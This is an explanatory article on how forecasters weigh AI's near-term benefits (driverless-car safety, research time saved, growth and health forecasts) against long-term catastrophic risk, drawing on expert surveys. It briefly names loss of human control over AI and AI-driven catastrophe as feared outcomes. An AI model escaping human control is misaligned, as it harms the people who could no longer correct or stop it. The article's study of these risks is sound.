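# Near-term benefits and long-term risks of AI: how forecasters and commentators weigh them

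## The claim that AI is good in the short run and dangerous in the long run

People who forecast the effects of artificial intelligence (AI) often expect it to do mostly good in the short run, through cheaper services, faster research and better medicine. The same forecasters see a long-run danger that could outweigh these benefits, up to and including human extinction. Anyone who accepts both views has to decide how much of the present gain, if any, is worth giving up to make the later disaster less likely.

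This claim predates today's chatbots. In January 2015 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, told Reddit users that he expected machines to first do many jobs for people without being superintelligent, which should be positive if people managed it well. "A few decades after that", they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. Quartz reprinted the answer in *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence is scary*. A few months later Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, told an interviewer that AI would most likely end the world, but "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". Galef (2015) quotes the remark in *Sam Altman Investing in 'AI Safety Research'*.

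Two later examples come from canvassings, which collect experts' written predictions without a scientific sample. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Humans* (Anderson, Rainie and Luchsinger, 2018) contains answers from a canvassing in the summer of 2018, when 979 people responded to a question about life with AI in 2030. Andrew McLaughlin, a former deputy chief technology officer of the United States, thought that the internet and networked AI bring "massive short-term benefits", along with harms that people may need decades to recognise. In late 2023 the Imagining the Digital Future Center (2024) at Elon University asked a similar group about 2040. Seth Herd, who works on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, answered that narrow AI, meaning systems of limited ability, would be hugely beneficial apart from the jobs it destroyed. He worried far more about artificial general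 intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, and expected a self-improving version in three to 15 years.

These statements all call AI good in the short run and dangerous in the long run, but they differ on what the danger is and when it might arrive. Gates put it decades away. McLaughlin meant hidden discrimination and arbitrary penalties in insurance, hiring and performance reviews. Those harms are far less severe than extinction and require no great advance in AI. Herd distinguished between two kinds of machine, and the dangerous kind might be only three years away.

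Versions of the claim also differ in strength. Greg Shannon, a computer security scientist who answered the same 2018 question as McLaughlin, put the ratio of better to worse at 4:1, falling to 2:1 in the long term. Shannon therefore expected the balance to worsen but stay positive, while in Altman's version it becomes negative.

### Three meanings of "long-term"

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, examined how researchers in AI ethics and policy use the two labels. They found that the labels combine several separate questions about an issue: when it arises, how capable the AI behind it is, how well people understand it, how much is at stake, and how long the consequences last. One guide to AI policy careers, for example, defined near-term issues by date, as those society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise, or get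 much worse, when AI is much more advanced.

Prunkl and Whittlestone treat certainty and severity as motives for choosing a topic, rather than as readings of the words "near" and "long". That seems right, and it leaves three senses to keep apart:

- Distance in time: how many years pass before the benefit or harm begins.
- Level of capability: how advanced an AI system has to be to cause it.
- Duration: how long the effects last once they have begun.

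A biased hiring system is a near-term problem in that it exists now and needs only modest AI. But if it keeps a group of people out of good jobs, their children may inherit the disadvantage. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers were neglecting such lasting effects of present systems, a concern that has since become more common. Elon News Network's *Elon University report urges institutions to lead response to AI's growing impact* (2026) describes a canvassing of experts that drew 386 responses. The experts saw the biggest risk in people slowly losing control and relying too heavily on AI for decisions, not in a sudden disaster.

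The confusion affects data as well as debate. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) sorted Swedish opinion articles by the type of risk they discussed. Its example of "long-term risk" was an article arguing that techniques like ChatGPT are only a small step away from AGI. If the article was right, the risk was close, so the label made sense only as a statement about capability. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives the example of Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, who used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably and contrasted them all with "immediate" risks.

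People who disagree about AI risk can talk past each other for a long time. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's warning about superhuman AI by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never depended on its coming soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem at that point.

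### Why the meanings came apart

When Gates answered that question in 2015, the three senses mostly coincided, so one word could cover them all. AI capable enough to threaten humanity seemed decades off, and its effects, if it came, would be permanent.

Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence will arrive have since moved from mid-century towards the near term, a shift that took five years according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026). Prediction markets and models based on computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. A large survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, 13 years earlier than the previous survey. The same researchers gave 2116 for the full automation of labour, so the estimates depend heavily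 on the question asked. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considered it plausible that AI would reach the level where many of the most severe risks are likely to emerge before 2030, and concluded that developers need safety measures they could put in place at any time. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and so has an interest in the matter, wrote that AI "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" in most relevant fields could be one to two years away, or considerably further. Forecasters outside the companies have given similarly early dates. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive during 2027, meaning roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI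 ones.

If forecasts like these are even roughly right, the classic long-term risk may arrive before many of the classic near-term harms are over, which would greatly weaken the usual argument from distance. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people reason about AI risk, records two speakers who made that argument: AGI is far off or its date is very uncertain, severe problems exist today, and so existential risk should not dominate current priorities. Someone who trusts the 2047 median can still argue this, but someone who expects AGI in 2027 needs another reason, such as the danger being improbable at any date.

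"Near-term" and "long-term" are clearest when they refer only to calendar time, divided at roughly 2035, and writers name capability or duration directly if they mean one of those. Herd's range for AGI, counted from late 2023, is 2026 to 2038, which includes years on both sides of that line.

### Near and far, benefits and harms

Even with the dates cleared up, the common claim covers only two of four combinations, since benefits and harms can each come early or late. A 2014 article, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, covered three of them. In it, the physicist Stephen Hawking, writing with Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, named autonomous weapons as a near-term concern. For the longer term, they hoped that AI might help to end war, disease and poverty, and feared that people might lose control of it. Herd's assistants are an example of the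 fourth combination, a near-term benefit.

| | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Cheap personal assistants with expert knowledge of psychology, finance and careers | An end to disease and poverty |
| Harms | Weapons that choose and attack targets on their own | Loss of human control over AI |

Some commentators say AI will be good in the short run and dangerous in the long run, while others expect the harm to come first and the benefits later. Bughin and Van Zeebroeck (2018), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI*, predicted "short-term pain before long-term gains", and feared that public anger over unequally shared benefits would turn people against the technology before the gains came. The two claims do not contradict each other, because AI could bring both benefits and harms in each period.

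Leaving out long-term benefits and near-term harms biases the comparison. Slowing AI down then seems to sacrifice only some convenience in the next few years, while continuing seems harmless until a catastrophe happens. Long-term benefits and dangers are also hard to separate. Amodei uses the same definition of "powerful AI" in an essay on its benefits and another on its dangers. If he is right that the same technology could bring both, a policy that postpones the long-term dangers also postpones much of the long-term benefit.

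Surveys seldom ask the same person about both the benefits and the harms of AI in both the short and the long run. The best source of forecasts on these questions is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of AI experts, practised forecasters and the public. Its organisers asked about AI's overall effect on society by 2040, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports. But they asked about major harms in a separate round, covered in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, and left benefits for the next round.

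### The concepts behind the forecasts

Most models compare a likely gain with an unlikely disaster using *expected value*, the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability. For example, if a project has a 90% chance of a benefit worth 10 and a 10% chance of a loss worth 50, its expected value is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so it looks worthwhile. In general, with benefit B and loss H, the expected value is zero when the probability of disaster is B / (B + H), which here is 10/60, or about 17%. This is the project's *risk cutoff*, the highest probability of disaster at which going ahead is still justified under the model. If the loss were 5,000 instead of 50, the cutoff would drop to about 0.2%. A dispute over how bad the worst outcome would be can therefore matter more than a dispute over how likely it is.

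*Existential risk* here means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* proposes limiting the term primarily to extinction, on the ground that looser usage has muddled the debate. That definition is simpler, but it leaves out a future in which people survive under the permanent control of machines, which is one of the outcomes that worry forecasters. In the forecasts that matter most here, a *global catastrophe* is an event that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years. Humanity might recover fully from such an event, so the probabilities of existential and global catastrophe are not interchangeable.

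A *conditional forecast* applies only if a stated condition is met. The 2027 date from Lifland and colleagues, for example, assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Readers who drop the condition may conclude that nothing can change the date, although Lifland and colleagues published the forecast partly to argue for a slowdown. Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts. They point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given action would change that chance.

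A *hazard rate* is the chance that something happens in a given month or year, provided it has not happened yet. A steady hazard of 1% a year produces a total risk of about 9.6% over ten years and 39% over fifty, less than the 10% and 50% that simple addition would give. A single year with a 10% hazard, followed by safety, gives almost the same ten-year total. The total risk from a steady hazard keeps growing as long as its cause remains, but if the danger is confined to a single year, it helps to prepare before that year begins. Ordinary deaths also have a hazard rate, and they continue while people wait for better medicine.

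The *discount rate* is the yearly percentage by which a model reduces the weight of later benefits and harms. A harm a century away counts for about 5% of the same harm today at a rate of 3%, and about 37% at 1%. Discounting makes a long-term risk negligible only if the harm is distant in time. A harm from advanced AI four years away keeps 89% of its weight at 3%. The rate matters a great deal for lasting effects, since a loss of one unit every year forever adds up to about 33 units at 3% and 100 at 1%.

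Many of the probabilities come from *superforecasters*, people with a record of high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that their accuracy persists over several years, but that evidence is about geopolitics, and AI has been harder for them to forecast. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. This is a reason not to treat superforecasters' probabilities as neutral, although it does not show that they also misjudge the chance of catastrophe, which tournaments can hardly score.

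### What any weighing has to include

Two people can accept the same forecasts and still reach opposite conclusions, as Sarma and colleagues observe of officials and venture capitalists, who may weigh security against innovation differently. A full comparison of AI's benefits and risks needs five inputs, not all of them forecasts, and a model that appears to omit one usually contains an unstated assumption about its value.

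1. The size of the benefits: how much richer, healthier or longer-lived AI would make people, and how soon.

2. The probability and severity of the harm. These are separate numbers, and the invented project above shows how far the second can move the answer.

3. An exchange rate between wealth and lives. Growth comes in money and catastrophe comes in deaths, so someone has to decide how large a risk of dying a given rise in income is worth. Extra income usually means less to people who already have plenty, which makes the rate depend on how rich they are to begin with.

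4. Whose interests count. On a *person-affecting view*, only people who exist, or who will exist anyway, matter to the choice. On an *impersonal view*, possible future people matter too, and extinction becomes far worse, because it also cancels every later generation. Longtermists, who regard improving the far future as a key moral priority, often reason in this second way. But the size of the stake does not settle the matter by itself. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that if the main arguments for existential risk from AI are weak, the case for spending on poverty, global health or climate change becomes relatively stronger.

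5. What waiting changes. If researchers use a delay to make AI safer, the delay lowers the hazard. If they learn nothing in the meantime, it only moves the same danger to a later date, and people who might have lived to see the benefits die before they arrive.

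## Benefits already measured and benefits forecast

The gains that researchers have measured from AI so far are small or limited to a single activity. Forecasters expect much larger gains by 2050 and 2100, especially if AI progresses rapidly. The case for moving fast depends mostly on these forecasts, since few people would accept a risk of catastrophe for the benefits already measured.

### Crashes that driverless cars avoid

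The clearest measured benefit comes from driverless taxis. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel and had been in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in 3.77 per million miles. By that estimate, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes, or 841 fewer in total. They had 95% fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, roughly three instead of 58.

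Police never hear about many crashes, whereas Waymo has to report every one in which someone alleges an injury, so the company raised the human rate on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%. Waymo also left freeways out of the human benchmark and gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. These choices look reasonable, and Waymo's rate of serious injuries is also lower than the human rate, which in that comparison has no correction for unreported crashes.

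The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, found a very similar result in an outside check, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in the same places. They had 68% fewer crashes of all kinds, although in Austin, where the sample was small, they had 4% more.

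The check is only partly independent, because the mileage came from Waymo. Other companies do not publish their mileage, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's record comes from urban roads it had mapped in advance, which leaves open how its cars would do elsewhere.

The crashes that Waymo's cars have avoided are a real benefit of AI, but a weak argument against slowing the development of the most advanced general-purpose models. A government could restrict the training of those models and leave Waymo's cars on the road.

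### More ideas than laboratories can test

Science matters more for the forecasts, because cures and economic growth both depend on it. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech, draws on 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of over 2,600 specialised scientific models, and a survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. The surveyed researchers said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and that they put most of this time back into research. Nearly half used AI every day.

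The seven hours are the scientists' own estimate, and the company that led the study sells AI. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, also points out that the respondents came from online panels, which may overrepresent heavy AI users. Among scientists who save time, 46% spend more than a quarter of it checking what the AI produced. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three-quarters.

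Even if the seven-hour figure were reliable, it would not mean that science as a whole had sped up by that much. About 41% of the scientists told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research, such as running physical experiments or collecting data.

Suppose a project takes ten months, four at a desk and six in the laboratory. If AI cuts the desk work to one month, the project takes seven months, about 1.4 times as fast. Even if AI eliminated the desk work, the laboratory work would still take six months, and further improvement in reading, writing or coding would not shorten it.

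The size of this obstacle depends on the field. A computer can check a mathematical proof against formal rules, but somebody has to make a predicted protein and test it in a living system. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who builds automated virtual laboratories, told Hall that real-world automation is mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating AI-generated ideas the biggest question that AI agents raise for science policy.

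A growing backlog could still be good news if it is full of promising ideas. Mihai Codreanu suspects that many of them are worth investigating, but he told Gamble (2026) in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* that the study had not examined their quality. About half of the respondents said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, so researchers may be producing more ideas but less ambitious ones, although most also reported broader research agendas.

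*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own users, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. In an accompanying survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. These respondents had signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers, and their forecast should not count as a measured gain.

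### What AI has added to the US economy

The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that data center construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026. This effect can't be observed directly, so he ran the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy with and without the additional investment and compared the results. The investment was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but he assumed that three-quarters of it went on imports, which do not add to US output, leaving about 0.3%. The stock market boom that came with the construction also made people richer on paper and more willing to spend. Including this effect raises the total to 0.6%.

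These numbers show very little about whether AI is useful, because building a data center adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone ever uses it. The same model implies that growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the following year if construction stopped and the stock gains disappeared.

A lasting benefit would show up in productivity, meaning how much the economy produces from a given amount of labour and equipment. Furman left productivity out of the simulation and described the signs of an improvement as "debatable and not large". Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) came to much the same view in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*. They found that AI's effect on aggregate productivity growth appeared small so far, and attributed the recent pickup to causes that predate generative AI. They also found that most firms were using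 AI lightly or not at all. The small effect may therefore reflect slow adoption more than weakness in the technology, and it could grow substantially even if the models stopped improving.

### Forecasts of economic growth

Economists forecasting to 2050 expect larger benefits, but not a break with history. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed five groups: academic economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and the general public. Each respondent first gave an overall forecast for the US economy, then separate forecasts assuming slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030.

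In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, research that used to take years takes months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. The scenarios describe only what AI can do, so forecasters have to judge how quickly regulators, firms and customers would let it do those things.

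The median respondent in every group expected annual growth of 2.5%. Official and private forecasters typically assume 2.0% in the medium run and 1.7% in the long run. If AI progressed rapidly, experts expected growth to rise to around 4% by 2050, and the economists among them expected 3.5%. An economy that grows by 4% a year instead of 2.5% is about 16% larger after ten years. That would be a substantial gain, though Karger and colleagues note that US growth after the Second World War offers a precedent.

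The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports the tenth wave of the LEAP survey, in which panelists answered similar questions between June 16 and July 7, 2026. The median expert expected advanced economies to be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The other survey's figure was 4%, but the two surveys had different respondents and covered different places. Staff of the same institute worked on both, so the surveys' broad agreement is weaker support than two unconnected surveys would give.

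Respondents disagreed widely. Karger and colleagues found that the experts' long-run forecasts varied more because of different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy than because of different expectations of AI progress. Faster AI progress will therefore not remove the main source of disagreement. For example, two economists can agree that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and still expect very different growth.

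Karger and colleagues review published estimates that differ widely. Daron Acemoglu calculated in 2024 that AI would add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7% over ten years, because most of the tasks it could affect were of low value or hard to automate reliably. Another 2024 estimate, by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, ranged from 0.5 to 1.3 points a year, and the upper end would make the economy about 14% more productive after a decade. Both estimates are based on what AI could do at the time, and models have improved greatly since.

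At the other extreme, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gave roughly even odds that growth would become explosive by 2100 if AI could broadly replace human labour. The argument for explosive growth is that AI would automate research as well as production. Better technology would then make it possible to build more AI, which would improve technology further. Scientists' growing backlogs suggest that this loop could stall at running experiments. Explosive growth therefore depends heavily on robotics, because machines would need to run experiments as well as propose them.

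The median expert on the LEAP panel saw a one-in-ten chance that advanced economies would grow by at least 10% in 2050, a rate at which output doubles about every seven years. An expected-value calculation that uses only the central forecast of 5% omits this possibility and so probably understates the average benefit.

### Forecasts of health and longer lives

About 2.5 million people died of tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2023. The median expert on the panel expected 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progress is slow, a fall of about 34%, and 500,000 if it is rapid, a fall of 80%. Forecasts from superforecasters and the public followed the same pattern, but with a smaller difference between slow and rapid progress.

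Only the difference between the scenarios, about 1.1 million deaths a year by 2050, can count as a benefit of faster AI, because the forecasters expected deaths to fall by 850,000 a year in any case. If that difference grew steadily from zero in 2030, it would add up to more than 11 million lives by 2050. This rough estimate assumes that faster AI causes the whole difference, but worlds with rapid AI progress might also be richer or better governed for other reasons.

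The median expert predicted that US life expectancy in 2100 would be 85 years under slow progress and 95 under rapid progress, up from 79 in 2023. These are *period* life expectancies, meaning how long newborns would live on average if that year's death rates applied throughout their lives. They do not predict how long people born in 2100 will live.

The ten-year difference looks less dramatic beside past gains. American life expectancy rose by about 13 years between 1946 and 2023. Over the same length of time, from 2023 to 2100, the experts expected it to rise by six years if AI progress is slow, less than half the earlier gain. If progress is rapid and AI beats people at most tasks by 2030, they expected a rise of 16 years, slightly more than the earlier gain.

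Some of the optimists argued that, even without new medicine, the United States could catch up with Monaco and San Marino, where people already live much longer. Others thought AI would deal with the main causes of death in a way that most Americans could afford. These life expectancy forecasts also appear in models that put a value on longer lives and compare it with the risk of extinction.

### Could AI cure most major diseases in ten years?

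In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years", which means between 2031 and 2036. He gives his father's death as a reason for urgency, since the disease that killed him became curable only a few years later.

The panel's numbers do not flatly contradict Amodei's claim about what AI could do, because the panel was forecasting what it expected to happen. Drugs can already cure most cases of tuberculosis and malaria and keep HIV under control, yet the three diseases still kill millions. Many of the forecasters blamed poverty and weak health systems for these deaths, and so doubted that AI-discovered treatments would matter much in the near term. Several others thought AI could reduce deaths by making the affected regions richer.

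Life expectancy in the United States is a better test, because medicine cannot yet cure many of the country's main causes of death. If AI cured most major diseases by 2036 and the cures reached most patients, life expectancy should rise steeply within a few years, and more than six decades would remain for further progress before 2100. A median forecast of 95 for 2100 is therefore hard to reconcile with cures for most major diseases by 2036, though it may be compatible with cures that arrive later.

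Evidence from laboratories supports the panel on timing. Researchers testing a drug to prevent dementia, for example, have to wait to see who develops the disease, however quickly an AI model designed the drug. Codreanu told Gamble that clinical testing, replication and expert judgement are core to the scientific method, and expected people to remain necessary for validation in the short and medium term. Amodei could reply that better drug candidates would fail less often, so each success would need fewer trials. That is plausible, but the gains measured so far are hours saved and ideas generated, which don't show that trials are succeeding more often.

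The panel may also be too cautious, as Todd found superforecasters had been about AI progress. But the rapid scenario already includes enormous progress by 2030, so the panel's forecasts for it would be too low only if the panel also underrates what such AI could do for medicine, and there is no track record for judging that.

The timing of AI's benefits matters as much as their eventual size when they are weighed against the risks. If cures for most diseases are five to ten years away, a delay of a year or two would lead to the deaths of many people who are now ill. If the gains arrive gradually over the century, the same delay would do much less harm in the near term. Amodei accepts the early date and still argues for slowing the improvement of AI models, because he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger.

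### What people would accept to give up AI

GDP misses much of the value that people get from free or cheap services. One way to measure that value is *willingness to accept*, the smallest payment for which a person would go without a technology for a given period. In a common method, a researcher asks people whether they would give up chatbots for a month for, say, $50. Anyone who refuses gets a series of rising offers, called a "bid ladder", until they accept. In some experiments the researcher carries out a few of the deals, which gives people a reason to answer honestly.

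The LEAP panel predicted the average answer among American adults who use chatbots. The median expert and the median superforecaster both put it at about $450 a month in 2026, or $5,400 a year. If AI progress is rapid, they expected it to reach $1,500 a month in 2030, or $18,000 a year. For comparison, the Forecasting Research Institute cites experiments from 2019 that valued search engines at $17,530 a year, email at $8,414 and digital maps at $3,648.

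The average can be far from what a typical user would say. Suppose nine of ten users would give up chatbots for $50 a month, while the tenth, who runs a business on them, would want $4,050. The mean is $450. It also depends on the highest offer in the bid ladder. If the offers stopped at $1,000, the survey would record the tenth user's value as $1,000 and the mean would fall to $145. The Institute's own survey used higher ladders than the earlier experiments, and the Institute warns that the figures are not directly comparable.

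The panellists also saw that heavy users were important. Those who gave high forecasts expected a growing minority to value AI extremely highly, while those who gave low forecasts expected new, more casual users to pull the average down.

These sums may exaggerate what society would lose without AI. A freelance translator might demand thousands of dollars to stop using it for a month, because competitors would keep using it and take the work. If all translators stopped together, each would lose less. The $450 also doesn't measure what people would lose by keeping today's models and waiting longer for better ones, because the question is about giving up AI altogether. The difference between $450 and $1,500 is a closer measure of that loss, but it also reflects four more years in which people learn to use AI and come to depend on it.

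### Who would receive the gains

A given rise in income does more good for poor people than for rich ones, so the total value of the gains depends on who receives them. The forecasts for poorer countries are not encouraging. Emerging and developing economies grew by 4.4% in 2025, and the median LEAP expert expected them to grow by close to 6% in 2050 under rapid AI progress. That is about one and a half percentage points faster, half the increase the same experts expected for advanced economies, and would only return developing countries to their pace of the 2000s. However, the experts saw a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 11%.

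Poorer countries would still grow faster than rich ones, but they would catch up more slowly. If output grows by 4.4% a year in poorer countries and 2% in rich ones, the ratio of rich to poor output halves in about 30 years. At 6% and 5%, it takes about 73 years. Some respondents feared that AI would close the usual route out of poverty, in which workers move from low-productivity jobs to better ones, often in factories. Robots could make it cheaper to bring that manufacturing back to rich countries.

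The pattern is similar within rich countries. Under rapid AI progress, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the wealthiest 10% of American households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050. The experts as a whole expected the share of adults in work or looking for it to fall from 62% to 55%. They attributed about half of that fall, or around 10 million jobs, to AI. Many LEAP forecasters expected richer Americans to gain more years of life than poorer ones.

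### Richer, healthier and no more satisfied

The panel did not expect any of this to make people much more satisfied with their lives. In the Gallup World Poll, people around the world rate their lives on a ladder from 0, the worst possible life, to 10, the best. The global average was 5.44 in 2025 and has barely changed in more than a decade. Most median forecasts for 2040 were between 5.5 and 5.6, whether AI progress was slow or rapid, and no group's median exceeded 6.1 in any scenario.

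The forecasters relied heavily on the historical record. The 2008 financial crisis, the COVID-19 pandemic and recent inflation had hardly shifted the global average, so they saw little reason to expect that AI would. Some added that the new wealth from AI would not be widely shared, or that people might lose their sense of purpose.

The ladder is a poor basis for concluding that the benefits of AI are worth very little, because only living people answer it. If AI prevents a million deaths a year, the survivors join the sample and may give the same answers as everyone else, leaving the average unchanged. Anyone who uses the average to dismiss AI's benefits should, for consistency, also use it to measure the harms, but a pandemic barely moved it, so many disasters would look harmless.

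The health and growth forecasts have a different limitation because they are medians. A forecaster who sees a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe, and otherwise expects American life expectancy to be around 95 in 2100, would still give a median close to 95, because the catastrophe affects only the bottom tenth of the distribution. The panel's benefit forecasts therefore do not already account for the danger.

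## Estimates of catastrophic risk

The panel that forecast AI's benefits had forecast its harms separately, in the ninth wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP survey, between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The questions covered harms ranging from online fraud to the deaths of a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave AI a 10% chance of causing that many deaths by 2100 if it progresses rapidly until 2030. Some safety researchers think the danger is much greater and much closer, and nobody has a track record of forecasting such events that could show who is right.

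### The chance of a global catastrophe

The largest disaster in the survey was a global catastrophe, defined as the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. At today's population, that would be over 800 million deaths, roughly ten times the toll of the Second World War. Panellists estimated the probability that AI would directly cause such a catastrophe under slow progress, where AI is only a capable assistant in 2030, and under rapid progress, where it matches or surpasses the best humans.

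| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The Institute describes a roughly fivefold increase between the scenarios, which fits the estimates for 2050 and 2100. The 2030 estimate increases more than twelvefold, from a very low base. Optimists and pessimists both attributed the increase to faster progress leaving governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether the harm would ever reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

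Each row gives the risk under one scenario, not the overall risk. Someone who thinks the two scenarios are equally likely, and ignores any scenarios in between, should put the overall risk by 2100 at 6%, while someone nearly certain of rapid progress should put it close to 10%.

The table also shows roughly when the experts expect the danger. Under rapid progress, the medians imply a hazard rate of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and 0.1% after that. Only a tenth of the century's risk falls before the end of 2030, so the median expert apparently does not expect one short, dangerous transition followed by safety.

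The median expert put the probability of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% under rapid progress. The Institute also calculated AI's share of each respondent's total, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress. By these figures, the risk from all other causes is about 5% in both scenarios, so the experts do not seem to have expected advanced AI to protect people much from other disasters.

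How forecasters divide catastrophic risk between AI and other causes depends on what they attribute to AI. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a disaster without it is hard to imagine. Others considered the main non-AI dangers substantial in their own right. If a terrorist used AI to design a virus, one forecaster might call the resulting pandemic an AI catastrophe and another a biological one.

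### Smaller disasters, fraud and lost democracies

The panel thought a much smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the public 35%. The death threshold is much easier to reach than the damage threshold, since a single airliner crash could kill 50 people. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems.

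Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the event, if it happens, will come by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% probability that it happens at all gives about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

Victims of online crime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion under slow AI progress and $70 billion under rapid progress, with a one-in-four chance of at least $93 billion in the rapid case. Many respondents thought deepfakes, automated targeting and personalised messages would drive the increase. If losses kept growing at the rate of the past three years, they would reach about $87 billion in 2031. The median expert therefore expected growth to slow even if AI gives criminals much better tools, which looks optimistic.

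The panel also forecast how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by the standards of the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index. China and Russia already are, while the United States, Germany, Japan, Britain, India, France, Italy and Canada are not. When asked to assume nothing about AI, the median expert expected about the same number in 2040. Under rapid AI progress, the median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join China and Russia, and a 5% chance that at least three would. Respondents with high forecasts argued that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. A country can lose its democracy without mass deaths, so the catastrophe figures may miss this harm. If AI also made such governments impossible to remove, the loss could be permanent and might count as existential.

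### How wording changes the answer

These forecasts depend heavily on how the event is defined and on what respondents assume people will do about it. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reports on another 2026 survey, in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks. The researchers defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The experts thought that 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if nobody acted to reduce them, according to the University of Queensland (2026).

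If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. They surely overlap, but unless they overlap almost completely, the combined chance is far above the 16% that LEAP's experts implied for 2031. LEAP's event requires only 50 deaths, so its probability should, if anything, be higher. Part of the gap comes from the condition, because LEAP's panellists could assume that governments and companies would respond to the danger. The list of 24 risks may account for more of it, since people who consider many specific disasters one at a time tend to give probabilities that add up to more than the single probability they would give for all of them together.

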